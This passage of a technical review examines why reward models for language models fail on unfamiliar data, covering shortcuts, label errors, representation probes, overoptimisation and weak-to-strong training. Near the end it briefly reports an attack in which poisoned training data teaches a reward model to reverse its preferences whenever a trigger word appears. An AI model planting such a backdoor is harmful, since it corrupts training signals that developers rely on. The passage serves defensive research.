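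Le and colleagues kept each dataset's own labels, and they acknowledge that their comparison doesn't separate the effect of labelling from the effects of prompts and answer styles. Experiments with a gold reward model come closer to separating them, because the same model labels everything. In Hong and colleagues' experiment, agreement with the gold model still fell when the answers came from unfamiliar language models. Different labelling standards can't explain that drop, so changing the answers can reduce agreement by itself.

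Cui and colleagues tried the opposite change, keeping the answers and the judge but altering the rubric. They replaced GPT-4's four separate scores with a single score for overall quality and retrained the reward model, with the same human datasets mixed in. Accuracy fell from 65.2% to 62.0% on WebGPT, but by at most one point on the other three datasets. The model had trained on human labels from those three, which may have hidden the effect of the new rubric. The drop on WebGPT may not come only from the mismatch in standards, because GPT-4 gave the overall scores one answer at a time, which Cui and colleagues suspect made the scores less consistent.

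## Shortcuts learned from correct labels

A reward model can learn the wrong rule even when every label is correct and the source and target follow the same standard. Suppose that only accuracy makes an answer better. The table shows how far the better answer exceeds the worse one in each of five pairs.

| Pair | Accuracy | Length, in hundreds of words |
|---|---|---|
| Source 1 | +1 | +1 |
| Source 2 | +1 | +2 |
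| Source 3 | +1 | +3 |
| Target 1 | +1 | −2 |
| Target 2 | +1 | −3 |

A model that scores accuracy ranks all five pairs correctly, while one that scores length ranks every source pair correctly and every target pair wrongly.

Suppose the score is a × accuracy + b × length, with both weights starting at zero. The first Bradley–Terry step moves each weight in proportion to its column's total over the source pairs, 3 for accuracy and 6 for length, so b starts out twice as large as a. With long training the weights approach equality, which separates the source pairs by the widest margin. The model still gets both target pairs wrong, because a lead of 1 in accuracy doesn't offset a deficit of 2 or 3 in length. Adding one source pair with the same differences as Target 1 would fix this, because with enough training b would shrink to a negligible fraction of a.

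In real datasets the better answer is sometimes the shorter one, but even unlimited data from the same distribution may not remove a learned preference for length. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways such a shortcut can survive when a language model is trained by DPO. Winners may be longer on average, so that length predicts the label directly, or length may correlate with the features that matter and get some of the weight that should go to them. But if the labels follow Bradley–Terry probabilities that depend only on quality, and the model can compute quality, the weights that minimise the expected loss put nothing on length. In that case the shortcut survives only if something keeps the model from reaching those weights, such as stopping early or a penalty for moving far from the starting model.

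### Simulated robots and error-free preferences

In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied the problem in simulated robots, where the true reward is known. They used a hand-written reward to label 52,326 pairs of robot movements without error, then trained small reward networks on them. The networks received positions, forces and other measurements directly, including everything needed to compute the true reward. The researchers then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true reward.

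| Task | Reward model's test accuracy | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The learned rewards scored the failing policies above the successful ones, so reinforcement learning was not at fault. In the feeding task, most training movements brought the spoon to the mouth from the front. The reward model learned the signed distance between spoon and mouth instead of its absolute value, so its score kept rising as the spoon moved past the mouth and behind the person's head. In the reaching task, the robot learned to fold its arm and spin. Removing irrelevant inputs such as joint speeds greatly improved reaching but did not help with feeding, where the shortcut came from a measurement that the true reward also uses.

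A separate feeding experiment shows the effect of a missing feature. When Tien and colleagues hid the food's location, success with the learned reward fell from 97.3% to 4.0%. A policy trained on the true reward still succeeded 99% of the time without this information, so only the reward model needed it.

The learned reward did better in HalfCheetah, a simulated running task where the true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed. When trained on the full set of pairs, it correctly ranked the policy trained on the true reward higher. Shortcuts are presumably less of a danger when the correct rule is just as simple.

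Tien and colleagues also simulated a user who sometimes chose the worse movement, which made just under 3% of the labels wrong. They compared the learned rewards with the true one using EPIC, which measures the distance between two reward functions over a chosen set of situations. In the feeding task, the reward learned from noisy labels was closer to the true one on the training distribution (0.136, against 0.165 with clean labels) but further from it on the distribution that reinforcement learning reached (0.164 against 0.130). These differences are small and come from one task, averaged over three seeds, and Duan and colleagues saw no such reversal when they flipped labels in language data. Label errors are not the only cause of this pattern. Enlarging the reward network also reduced the distance on the training distribution (0.210 against 0.233) and increased it on the other (0.707 against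 0.598).

### When one model supplies every label

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* applied this kind of control to language models. A "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one it scored higher as the winner. The labels therefore contained no errors by the gold model's standard, which was the only standard used. The researchers trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels, then optimised policies against the proxies.

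The gold score first rose and then fell. When the proxy picked the best of n answers, the average gold score followed

R(d) = d(α − βd),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the picked answers have moved from the policy's usual ones. The gold score peaks at d = α/2β, and by twice that distance the whole gain is gone. Larger proxies and more data gave better gold scores. Going over the same data four times instead of once made no difference to the gold score, while four times as much data improved it substantially. This is what we would expect if the proxies needed new pairs to rule out wrong rules, although new pairs help in other ways too.

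Random error in the proxy's scores would not produce this fall on its own. If the proxy's score equals the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, then each extra point of proxy score brings on average

Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise))

points of gold score. That fraction is always positive, so the gains would shrink but never reverse. The fall therefore requires either noise with a different distribution or errors that depend on the answer, as they would if the proxy gave too much credit for length. But every proxy was smaller than the gold model and may have lacked some of its features. The experiment shows that a reward model can fail without label noise or mismatch, and leaves open how much of the failure comes from shortcuts.

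*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later reported the same rise and fall for DPO and related methods, which don't use a separate reward model. GPT-4 was the judge. Correcting for length did not remove the decline and may have made it worse. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as length.

Aouad and colleagues have since found that with M comparisons and a KL budget of K, the attainable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K). In their theoretical model, each answer's reward is an independent draw from a normal distribution. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, so no policy's expected reward can exceed that of the best of 2M draws, which grows as √log M. This limit is the same for noisy and noiseless labels. It doesn't come from a shortcut either, since answers in the model have no features to generalise from. In experiments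 with up to 300,000 comparisons, the formula explained 97–99% of the variation in gold scores. If data is the limiting factor, going from 30,000 to 300,000 comparisons raises the gain by only about 11%.

### Shortcuts in human preference data

Shortcuts are harder to identify with human preferences because nobody knows the true reward. In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) looked for them by measuring what a reward model learns from each pair. They trained 25 copies of a 1-billion-parameter Llama reward model on different subsets of a dataset, so that 20 copies trained on each pair and five did not. A pair's memorisation score is the average probability that the 20 copies give to the labelled winner, minus the average from the other five. A high score means that the models get the pair right only if they have trained on it.

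They did this for two datasets, PRISM and Community. PRISM has about 58,000 pairs, with answers from 21 language models. Community has about 137,000 pairs, with a single model writing all the answers at each turn. Language models annotated every answer with 84 features, such as length, politeness and whether it complied with the request. A small network then predicted the models' performance on each pair from the differences in these features and from information about the users and the conversations. It explained between 33% and 63% of the variation in performance.

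The strength of the user's preference was one of the best predictors of memorisation. When a user strongly preferred one answer, training on that pair greatly improved the models' performance on it, but they did little better on strong preferences they had not seen. Verhoeven and colleagues consider this a waste, since memorisation would be more useful for close or controversial pairs. The training objective for PRISM included preference strength, which may explain part of the pattern, but the pattern also appeared in Community, where the models never received that information directly.

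The models also memorised incidental details of how the datasets were built. In PRISM, the strongest predictor was which language model had written each answer. In Community, the models did much worse on unseen pairs from users with at most a secondary education. Those users did not differ from the rest in their English or the topics they discussed, but nearly all of them were recruited in a second wave.

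On unseen pairs, the models favoured longer answers and answers that complied with the request. They had to memorise the exceptions, such as pairs where the preferred answer was a refusal or a single word.

Some of these habits are reasonable on the source data. The PRISM reward models' ranking of the 21 language models matched people's preferences fairly well, so recognising which model wrote a response helped predict the label. The habit becomes a shortcut on target data written by other models. Held-out pairs from PRISM would not reveal the problem, because the same 21 models wrote them. Verhoeven and colleagues repeated a smaller version of the experiment with a larger Llama model and reached the same conclusions. They caution that their results are associations and that five held-out copies give only a rough estimate for each pair.

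In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) rewrote answers to add length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness while keeping the rest as similar as they could. People and four reward models trained on the Skywork preference data then chose between the versions. The models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of the pairs, and on more than half of those that tested jargon or vagueness. Across the five features, the correlation between having more of a feature and being preferred averaged +0.36 for the models and −0.12 for people.

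Bharadwaj and colleagues then searched 2,500 of the training pairs for the source of these preferences. When only one answer used a list, it had won 65.5% of the time, and when only one used jargon, it had won 54.4%. They conclude that reward models amplify small imbalances in the data. However, the size of the imbalance does not predict how much the models disagree with people. The models came closest to agreeing with people on lists, which people also liked, while jargon produced some of the worst disagreement despite its smaller imbalance. The base model may supply part of the preference, as it did for love and freedom in Christian and colleagues' experiments.

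### Attempts to remove shortcuts

One remedy is to add training pairs that break the correlation. Bharadwaj and colleagues took pairs in which neither answer had a given bias, rewrote the losing answer to include it, and kept the original winner. Fine-tuning on the new pairs cut average disagreement with people from 39.4% to 32.5%. Disagreement fell by 22.8 points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery. Because only the losing answers in the new pairs contain the bias, a model can lower its loss by penalising the feature wherever it appears, which is a shortcut in the opposite direction.

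Ties avoid this problem. A tie is a pair of equally good answers that differ only in a feature such as length. A coin flip picks the winner, so the label carries no information about quality. If the model scores the longer answer higher by m, training on the tie pushes the gap towards zero in proportion to tanh(m/2). A tie has no effect if the model already scores both answers equally, so Moya and colleagues propose choosing the ties with the largest gaps. These ties reduced reliance on the shortcut about as much as randomly selected ones did, and fewer were needed.

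Another approach gives less weight to pairs that seem to teach a shortcut. In *DynaCF*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) prepare versions of each winning answer with small changes to its wording and formatting. During training, they measure how much these changes shift the pair's score gap under the current model. The larger the shift, the less weight they give the pair. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model trained this way on HelpSteer3 scored 50.0% on RM-Bench's hard pairs, compared with 41.3% after ordinary training. An 8-billion-parameter model improved from 49.8% to 54.4%.

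*Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) adds a signal for relevance instead. The method trains a decoder to reconstruct a representation of the prompt from the answer, on the theory that padding and flattery don't help with the reconstruction. Using the reconstruction error as a regulariser raised the RewardBench accuracy of a 9-billion-parameter model from 83.2% to 86.8%. But the decoder can reconstruct the prompt poorly from a refusal even when refusing is the right answer, so the method switches the signal off for pairs where the preferred answer gives a much worse reconstruction than the rejected one.

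Researchers can also edit the representation of a finished reward model. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) used a language model to expand correct maths answers from an average of 171 words to 477. An older reward model favoured the expanded answers. Several newer ones, whose developers had tried to remove the preference for length, favoured the shorter answers and sometimes ranked a short wrong answer above a long correct one. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) also found that ordinary reward models penalised longer maths answers.

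Fein and colleagues computed the difference between the average hidden states of long and short correct answers, scaled it to a vector p of length 1, and replaced each hidden state h with

h − (p·h)p.

This removes the hidden state's component along p before the reward head uses it. The bias shrank in both kinds of model without loss of accuracy, so in these cases the hidden states still contained the information needed to judge correctness. The method also worked for a bias against answers that express uncertainty. It did not work well for flattery or for a preference for the style of particular language models, which a single direction apparently doesn't capture.

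Removing one shortcut may increase reliance on another. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama policy against a Skywork reward model and subtracted a length penalty from the reward. As they raised the penalty, the average answer shrank from 204 tokens to 170, as intended. But the policy's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. Neither confidence nor accuracy changed when they trained without the penalty. Hedging takes words, and reward models tend to favour confident answers anyway, so dropping the hedges was an easy way to shorten answers.

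Lamparth and colleagues also prove that a fixed test set can't detect such a substitution. They construct four cases that have the same reward model, correction and test-set scores, and differ only in the policy before optimisation. The correction succeeds in the first case, succeeds with a side effect in the second, shifts the bias to another feature in the third and overcorrects in the fourth. To tell these cases apart, developers have to optimise a policy with and without the correction, then compare the two resulting policies' true performance and other biases. They surveyed 30 published methods and found none for which all of these results were reported, so a method that improves a benchmark score may still have shifted the bias to another feature.

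### Is a shortcut a failure of data or of representation?

In the five-pair example at the start, changing either the source pairs or the representation is enough to fix the failure. An extra source pair removes the shortcut without changing the representation. If the hidden states instead encode length in thousands of words rather than hundreds, training on the same three source pairs ends with b at a tenth of a, and the model ranks both target pairs correctly. This rescaling adds no information and only makes length a less convenient way to separate winners from losers.

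In real reward models too, whether a pair teaches a shortcut seems to depend on what the model has already learned as well as on the dataset. When DynaCF's weights were fixed before training began, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 38.5% on the hard pairs, lower than with ordinary training. When implicit and explicit reward models were trained on the same pairs, the implicit ones came to rely on particular words, while the explicit ones learned a more general rule.

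A shortcut differs from the representational failures described earlier because the representation can still contain the needed feature, undamaged. It also differs from label noise and mismatch because the labels are already correct, so relabelling the same pairs would change nothing. A shortcut is best described as a gap in what the source pairs cover, which does more harm with some representations than with others.

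This makes shortcuts easy to mistake for bad representations or bad labels. If a new base model relies less on length, its gain on the target looks like evidence that the old representation was bad. If better annotation comes with new prompts and answers, as it did for Skywork-Reward-V2, the gain looks like evidence that the old labels were wrong. An experiment that varies only the labels and the model will make a shortcut's harm look like the fault of one or the other. Refitting only the reward head on pairs that break the correlation could help separate these cases.

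## Testing whether the information is still in the representation

When a reward model ranks answers from a target distribution badly, the problem may be in its hidden states or in the reward head that computes rewards from them. A linear probe can help tell which. The experimenter freezes the fine-tuned network, discards its reward head, and uses the usual Bradley–Terry loss to fit a new linear head on correctly labelled pairs from the target distribution. The experimenter then measures the new head's accuracy on other pairs from that distribution.

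The result means little until the experimenter fits the same probe on the untouched pretrained model. The accuracies below are invented to show how to read the comparison.

| Original head | New head on the fine-tuned model | New head on the pretrained model | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 75% | 70% | The information survived and the old head misused it |
| 60% | 62% | 70% | Fine-tuning lost usable information |
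| 60% | 61% | 61% | The pretrained model never offered the information in linear form |

Target labels that are too noisy for any model to predict could also explain the last row. Retraining the whole network on the same target pairs gives a ceiling for comparison.

The earlier worked example of feature distortion belongs in the second row. The head could read only one number, and fine-tuning changed that number from x₁ + x₂ to 1.261x₁ + x₂. A new head can only rescale it, so it still gets some close pairs wrong, while a probe on the pretrained feature gets every pair right. If the network had kept 1.261x₁ and x₂ as two separate numbers, a new head with weights of 0.793 and 1 would have undone the distortion. Real hidden states contain thousands of numbers, so a new head can often undo such changes.

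If accuracy recovers with the new head, the representation was good enough, but we still don't know why the old head was bad. Wrong labels, a different labelling standard and a shortcut can all produce a bad head on good features. The new head also learns the target's labelling standard from its labels, so we'd expect accuracy to recover even if the old head had only learned a different standard.

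Fitting the new head on source labels instead tests whether the source data leads a linear head to a rule that also works on the target. In the earlier five-pair example, a head refitted on the three source pairs would again put equal weight on accuracy and length and get both target pairs wrong, even though accuracy is still undamaged in the representation. Le and colleagues fitted their probes on source labels, so a low score on one of their targets wouldn't show that the information was missing.

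### Refitting the last layer of image and text classifiers

Two papers from 2022 argued that the last layer often causes the failure. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) trained networks to tell waterbirds from landbirds in pictures where 95% of the birds appeared against the matching background. Accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background (worst-group accuracy) was 73.8%. When the same network was tested on birds against plain grey, its worst-group accuracy was 93.7%, close to the 95.5% of a network trained on plain grey. So the network had learned to recognise the birds but gave the background too much weight.

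Kirichenko and colleagues then replaced the last layer with a new one, fitted on a small held-out set in which every combination was equally common. They did the same for three other tasks, two of them with text. The table compares the new layer's accuracy on the worst group with that of Group DRO, which trains the whole network with extra weight on the worst group.

| Task | Shortcut | Original head | New head | Group DRO |
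|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird or landbird | Background | 74.9% | 92.9% | 91.4% |
| Blond hair in portraits | Gender | 46.9% | 88.3% | 88.9% |
| How two sentences relate | Negation words | 65.9% | 74.7% | 77.7% |
| Toxic comments | Social group mentioned | 55.6% | 70.1% | 69.9% |

Refitting lowered average accuracy on the bird pictures from 98.1% to 94.2%, because the background helps predict the label in the source data.

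It also had a limit in one set of images, where a handwritten digit sat above a picture of a car or truck. A new head could not identify the vehicle well from the hidden states when the digit predicted it perfectly, but could when the digit was right 99% of the time. Apparently, a perfect shortcut can keep a network from learning the harder feature at all, but a few exceptions are enough to prevent this. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) found that on medical data the method could raise accuracy on the worst group but left the model susceptible to spurious correlations.

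In *Domain-Adjusted Regression*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2022) fine-tuned an image network on several domains, such as different styles of picture, and froze it. They then fitted a new last layer using images from every domain, including the one reserved for testing. Accuracy on new images from the test domain was 10 to 15 points higher than with the best existing methods. It was usually close to the accuracy of a network trained in full on all the domains, although the gap was about 5 points on a few of them. Fitting the last layer on pretrained features without fine-tuning gave much lower accuracy, so fine-tuning on other domains had made the features more useful for the test domain.

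Kumar and colleagues found that fine-tuning can lower out-of-distribution accuracy in image models. This doesn't necessarily contradict the result above, because the heads in their comparison were trained only on source data. Fine-tuning can make a representation more informative about the target even if the head uses that information badly.

### Do weak labels make the right answer harder to read?

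The labels in those experiments were mostly correct. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, applied similar probes to models that had learned from wrong ones. They worked at OpenAI and used base models from the GPT-4 family. Their main measure was the share of the performance gap that the student recovers,

(student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher),

where the ceiling is the strong model's accuracy when it learns from correct labels. On 22 language tasks, such as judging sentiment or answering science questions, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap. On the preference data behind ChatGPT's reward models, students usually recovered only about 10%, and almost never more than 20%.

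The student lost some accuracy on reward modelling by imitating the teacher's mistakes. When the student was much larger than the teacher, its accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the data. Stopping training at peak accuracy recovered about another 5% of the gap, but finding that peak requires correct labels.

Changing the representation helped more. Burns and colleagues first trained the strong model to predict the text of the prompts and answers, ignoring which answers people had preferred. When they then trained it on weak labels, it recovered an extra 10–20% of the gap, even against a ceiling model that had received the same extra training. Combined with stopping at the ideal point, this brought the total to 30–40%. Some of the answers may have come from people or stronger models, so the extra training could have leaked a little information about quality. In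 preliminary experiments, neither LoRA nor fitting the head first, which Kumar and colleagues had proposed as a remedy for distortion, improved the results.

Burns and colleagues ran the experiment most relevant to the degradation account on a subset of the language tasks. A linear probe fitted to the base model with correct labels was 72% accurate on average, while fine-tuning the whole model on correct labels reached 82%. They then fine-tuned the model on weak labels, froze it, and fitted a probe with correct labels. This probe scored 78%, well above the accuracy of the weakly trained model's own predictions. Fine-tuning on flawed labels had made the right answer easier for a probe to recover, and much of the remaining error was in the head.

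This counts against the simplest version of the degradation account, in which bad labels erase what the model learned in pretraining. It doesn't rule out more selective damage, because the test examples came from the same distribution as the training data and the probes tested only the task the model was trained on. A reward model could become better at representing helpfulness on the source distribution while losing features that matter only on the target distribution. The tasks were also ordinary classification tasks, and Burns and colleagues don't report the same probe for reward models, where weak labels worked worst.

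### Errors that a student can imitate

Burns and colleagues also varied the kind of error while keeping the number the same. In one experiment, they froze a model's hidden states on science questions and let each weak teacher read only some of the numbers in them. The student could read all of them, so it could copy the teacher exactly, and it was hardly more accurate than the teacher. When they instead flipped the same share of labels at random, the student became much more accurate than its labels.

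A further experiment combined systematic and random label errors by randomly flipping some labels from a teacher that could read 300 numbers. The student's accuracy ended up close to the teacher's accuracy before the flips, because the student averaged out the random errors but kept the systematic ones. The hidden states never changed in these experiments, so all the damage was in the head. A reward model can therefore fail because of systematic label errors even when its representation is still good.

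Fine-tuning the whole model gave similar results. The student learned the errors quickly when the wrong labels were all on the longest prompts, but its accuracy often kept improving throughout training when the errors were random. In an extreme version, Burns and colleagues added the teacher's answer to the end of every prompt, which made copying trivial. Students then recovered about 0.2% of the gap on average, compared with about 20% on the original tasks.

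### Measuring how far the representation moved

Researchers can also compare the hidden states of the pretrained and fine-tuned models directly. Suppose X holds the pretrained model's hidden states for many texts, with one row per text, and Y holds the fine-tuned model's. Each column is shifted to have an average of zero. Linear centred kernel alignment (CKA) is then

‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. CKA runs from 0 to 1. It stays at 1 if fine-tuning only rotates the hidden states or multiplies them all by the same number.

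Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds the direction in X and the direction in Y whose values correlate most strongly across the texts. It then finds further pairs of directions, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones. Researchers often summarize the result as the average correlation across pairs, which is 1 whenever Y differs from X only by a linear change that a new head could reverse. CCA needs many more texts than the hidden state has dimensions, because otherwise it finds near-perfect correlations by chance.

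CKA can change a lot without any harm to the reward model, or barely change when the harm is severe. Suppose the hidden states vary in two uncorrelated directions, with variance 100 in the first and 1 in the second, and people's preferences depend only on the second.

| What fine-tuning does to the second direction | CKA | Average CCA correlation | Accuracy of a new head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erases it | 0.99995 | 0.5 | 50% |
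| Stretches it 100-fold | 0.02 | 1 | Unchanged |

High-variance directions dominate CKA, so it barely changes when the only direction that matters is lost. CCA does better here only because there are two directions. In a hidden state with 4,096 dimensions, losing one direction would lower the average correlation by about 0.0002.

Le and colleagues used both measures to track drift, and their best model was not the one that stayed closest to its pretrained version. Puri and Prakash's medical experiment shows the same problem with a simpler measure, the angle between answers. Harmless and harmful labels shrank that angle about equally, but only the harmful ones reversed the model's preference.

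### Looking inside reward models

Recent probes of preference models cover parts of the full test. In *Probing Preference Representations*, Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025) froze published reward models and fitted linear classifiers to predict six properties of an answer, including harmlessness, correctness and verbosity. On the easier version of their benchmark, a reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B averaged 79.6%, compared with 75.2% for the Llama baseline. Two reward models built on the older Llama 3 scored 76.1% and 76.4%, against a baseline of 71.8%. Taken at face value, these results suggest that preference training made the properties easier to detect with a linear classifier, much as Burns and colleagues found for fine-tuning on weak labels.

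These results warrant caution, partly because the baselines may not be untouched models. Huo and colleagues describe them at one point as having been trained on preference data. Some of the probes also seem to have learned nothing. Probes on five different reward models scored exactly 90.9% on complexity, as they would if each always guessed the more common class. Each probe trained for a single pass of roughly 100 small updates, which may not have been enough. A small Gemma-based reward model scored 54.5% on harmlessness, 14 points below the Gemma baseline, but this may reflect a failed probe rather than lost information, because a 13-billion-parameter model from a different family also scored exactly 54.5%.

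*Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (Kirin, 2026) tested how well a model's hidden states predict human preferences before any reward training. It used Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, which passes each token through the same layers four times. A linear probe on the frozen hidden states picked the preferred reply in 61.5% of held-out HH-RLHF pairs. Picking the longer reply was right only 51.8% of the time, so length alone doesn't explain the probe's accuracy. Le and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter Llama models, fine-tuned on correct labels, scored about 72.5% on each of the dataset's helpful and harmless parts. Because the models differ so much, the 11-point gap is at most a rough guide to what fine-tuning adds.

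A small nonlinear network that scored each reply separately reached 64.9% on Kirin's pairs, so the representation held some information about preferences that a linear head couldn't use. The linear probe scored 60.6% when it read the states from all four passes, slightly worse than when it read only the last. Those states include everything in the last pass, so the drop can't be due to missing information. The probe had four times as many weights to fit on the same data, and the difference was within the margin of error. A drop of about a point between a pretrained and a fine-tuned model is similarly weak evidence that the representation was damaged.

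Kirin had earlier reported, then withdrew, much higher accuracies of 84.5% for a linear probe and 95.2% for a larger evaluator. The probe's test examples had come from its own training pairs. The evaluator's tests had always put the preferred reply first, and in 75.8% of pairs it picked the first reply in both orders. Averaging over both orders lowered its accuracy to 64.7%. In a later version, cutting off the ends of long conversations removed the replies from some pairs, which lowered the probe's accuracy by 4 to 5 points. Errors of this size could easily reverse the conclusion of a test for lost information.

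Other researchers use sparse autoencoders to find which features a reward model relies on. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that represents a hidden state as a combination of many candidate features, only a few of which are active at once. Training penalizes both reconstruction error and each active feature, and people can often interpret the features that result. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) builds one into the reward model so that each score can be traced to a small number of features. *SAFER* (2025) describes a way to find safety-related features and tests it by using those features to poison or clean the training data.

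*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) applies the technique to failures. The researchers altered answers without changing their substance until the reward model reversed its preference. In one case, they added a warning to the correct date for the signing of the Declaration of Independence and a reassurance to the wrong one. A classifier could detect such changes much more reliably from the autoencoder's features than from the raw hidden states. Because the features are computed from those hidden states, the hidden states already contained the information in a less accessible form. Suppressing the features that the changes had activated, or learning a correction from all the features, substantially reduced wrong preferences without retraining the reward model.

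One of their attacks used poisoned training data to teach the model to reverse its preferences whenever a particular word appeared in the prompt. The proposed remedies act on the representation, even though the weakness came from the data. Successfully repairing the hidden states is therefore poor evidence that the representation was the original cause.

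## Measuring both causes in one experiment

An experiment has to vary both labels and representations to measure how much of a loss in accuracy comes from each. Le and colleagues came closest to this. They trained strong models on gold labels, on weak labels, and on weak labels with a penalty for changing the hidden states, then tested each model on datasets it had not seen.

### The datasets and the labels

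Three of their datasets concern helpfulness (Anthropic Helpful, HelpSteer3 and UltraFeedback) and three concern harmlessness (Anthropic Harmless, PKU-SafeRLHF and RAIL, a small dataset from work on evaluating responsible AI). They tested every reward model on held-out pairs from its own source and from the other two datasets in the same category, which gives 12 combinations of source and target. They ran all 12 with Llama and again with Qwen, where a 1.7-billion-parameter teacher labelled data for an 8-billion-parameter student. They used no target examples in training, and each accuracy is an average over three random seeds.

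A student learns from the teacher's probabilities. If the teacher gives probability q to answer a beating answer b, and the student gives p, the loss on the pair is

−[q log p + (1 − q) log(1 − p)].

This is lowest when p = q, so a student that fits its training data perfectly copies the teacher's uncertainty as well as its mistakes.

Le and colleagues compared this ordinary weak-label training with two existing methods. Confidence-based training adds a term that favours confident predictions, which makes the student less likely to imitate the teacher's errors. SEAM instead changes the labels by having the strong pretrained model write reasons based on general principles before the weak model chooses the winner.

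The teachers that produced the weak labels were nearly as accurate as strong models trained on gold labels, scoring on average 2.2 points lower on held-out source pairs. For Qwen on PKU-SafeRLHF, the teacher scored 87.97% and the gold-label model 88.05%. Weak-to-strong success is usually measured as the share of this gap that the student recovers, but that share becomes meaningless when the gap is so small, and differences in accuracy points are easier to interpret. For example, one student scored 2.2 points above the 87.97% teacher, which counts as recovering about 2,700% of the gap.

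### How anchoring works

To limit the pull of weak labels towards features specific to the source, Le and colleagues propose representation anchoring (ANCHOR), which keeps a frozen copy of the pretrained model next to the student during training. Write h_t for the student's final-layer hidden state at token t of an answer and h⁰_t for the frozen copy's. If the answer has n tokens and each hidden state contains d numbers, the distance between the two models on prompt x and answer y is

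D(x, y) = (1 / nd) · Σ_t ‖h_t − h⁰_t‖².

The loss on a pair of answers y_a and y_b becomes

−[q log p + (1 − q) log(1 − p)] + λ·[D(x, y_a) + D(x, y_b)],

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Le and colleagues settled on λ = 0.0001. At that strength, moving every number in both answers' hidden states by 1 adds only 0.0002 to the loss, while the loss from a coin-flip prediction is 0.69. Small movements are therefore almost free, but the cost grows with the square of the distance.

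Yang and colleagues' GRM lets hidden states change as long as they can still be used to predict text, whereas ANCHOR penalises any change, even a rotation that loses no information and that a new reward head could undo.

### Dividing the gap

Let A(S, T) be the accuracy on target T of a strong model trained on gold labels from source S, and W(S, T) the accuracy of one trained on weak labels from S. The reference point is A(T, T), the accuracy of a strong model trained on the target's own gold labels. Subtracting and adding A(S, T) gives

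A(T, T) − W(S, T) = [A(T, T) − A(S, T)] + [A(S, T) − W(S, T)].

The left side is the out-of-distribution gap. On the right, A(T, T) − A(S, T) is the gap that remains under gold source labels, and A(S, T) − W(S, T) is the additional accuracy lost with weak labels. For Llama, with HelpSteer3 as the source and Anthropic Helpful as the target, A(T, T) is 72.64%, A(S, T) is 60.98% and W(S, T) is 54.42%. The total gap is 18.22 points, of which 11.66 remain under gold labels and 6.56 come from weak labels.

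The gap under gold labels is 5.22 points, averaged over all 24 combinations of model family, source and target. The next table gives the averages for each way of training on weak labels. The in-distribution column shows how far the students fell below gold-label models on their own source.

| Training on weak labels | In-distribution gap | Out-of-distribution gap | Out-of-distribution gap minus 5.22 |
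|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.01 | 6.37 | 1.15 |
| Confidence-based | 1.56 | 6.27 | 1.05 |
| SEAM | 8.73 | 8.05 | 2.83 |
| ANCHOR | −0.11 | 5.45 | 0.23 |

Weak labels account for 1.15 of the 6.37 points lost under ordinary training, or about 18%. The rest are lost even with the best labels available in the source dataset.

Weak labels lowered accuracy almost as much on the source (1.01 points) as on the targets (1.15). Duan and colleagues' models showed the same pattern when labels were flipped at random. On average, then, weak labels made these reward models slightly worse on both the source and the targets, with little extra harm to transfer. Anchoring also had similar effects on both, raising accuracy by 1.12 points on the source and 0.92 on the targets. If it worked mainly by protecting features that matter only for unfamiliar inputs, it should have helped more on the targets.

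The 18% also depends on how bad the weak labels are. A teacher that scores only 2 points below a gold-label model can do little harm, and a worse one would raise the share. Weak labels may even be better than gold labels in one respect, because a teacher tends not to reproduce random errors in its training data. On 5 of the 12 sources (six datasets for each of two model families), students trained in the ordinary way on weak labels scored higher in-distribution than students trained on gold labels.

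### The spread behind the averages

The individual accuracies allow the same calculation for each combination. All figures are in accuracy points, and a negative drop means the weak-label student scored higher than the gold-label one.

| Source → target | Llama: gap under gold labels | Llama: cost of weak labels | Llama: cost with ANCHOR | Qwen: gap under gold labels | Qwen: cost of weak labels | Qwen: cost with ANCHOR |
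|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 → Anthropic Helpful | 11.7 | 6.6 | −0.2 | 12.9 | −1.0 | 1.6 |
| HelpSteer3 → UltraFeedback | 3.8 | 4.8 | 1.7 | 5.6 | 4.3 | −0.2 |
| Anthropic Helpful → HelpSteer3 | 11.6 | −1.1 | 1.4 | 13.9 | −1.9 | −5.2 |
| Anthropic Helpful → UltraFeedback | 5.8 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 2.2 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| UltraFeedback → HelpSteer3 | 8.1 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 9.5 | −1.1 | 0.0 |
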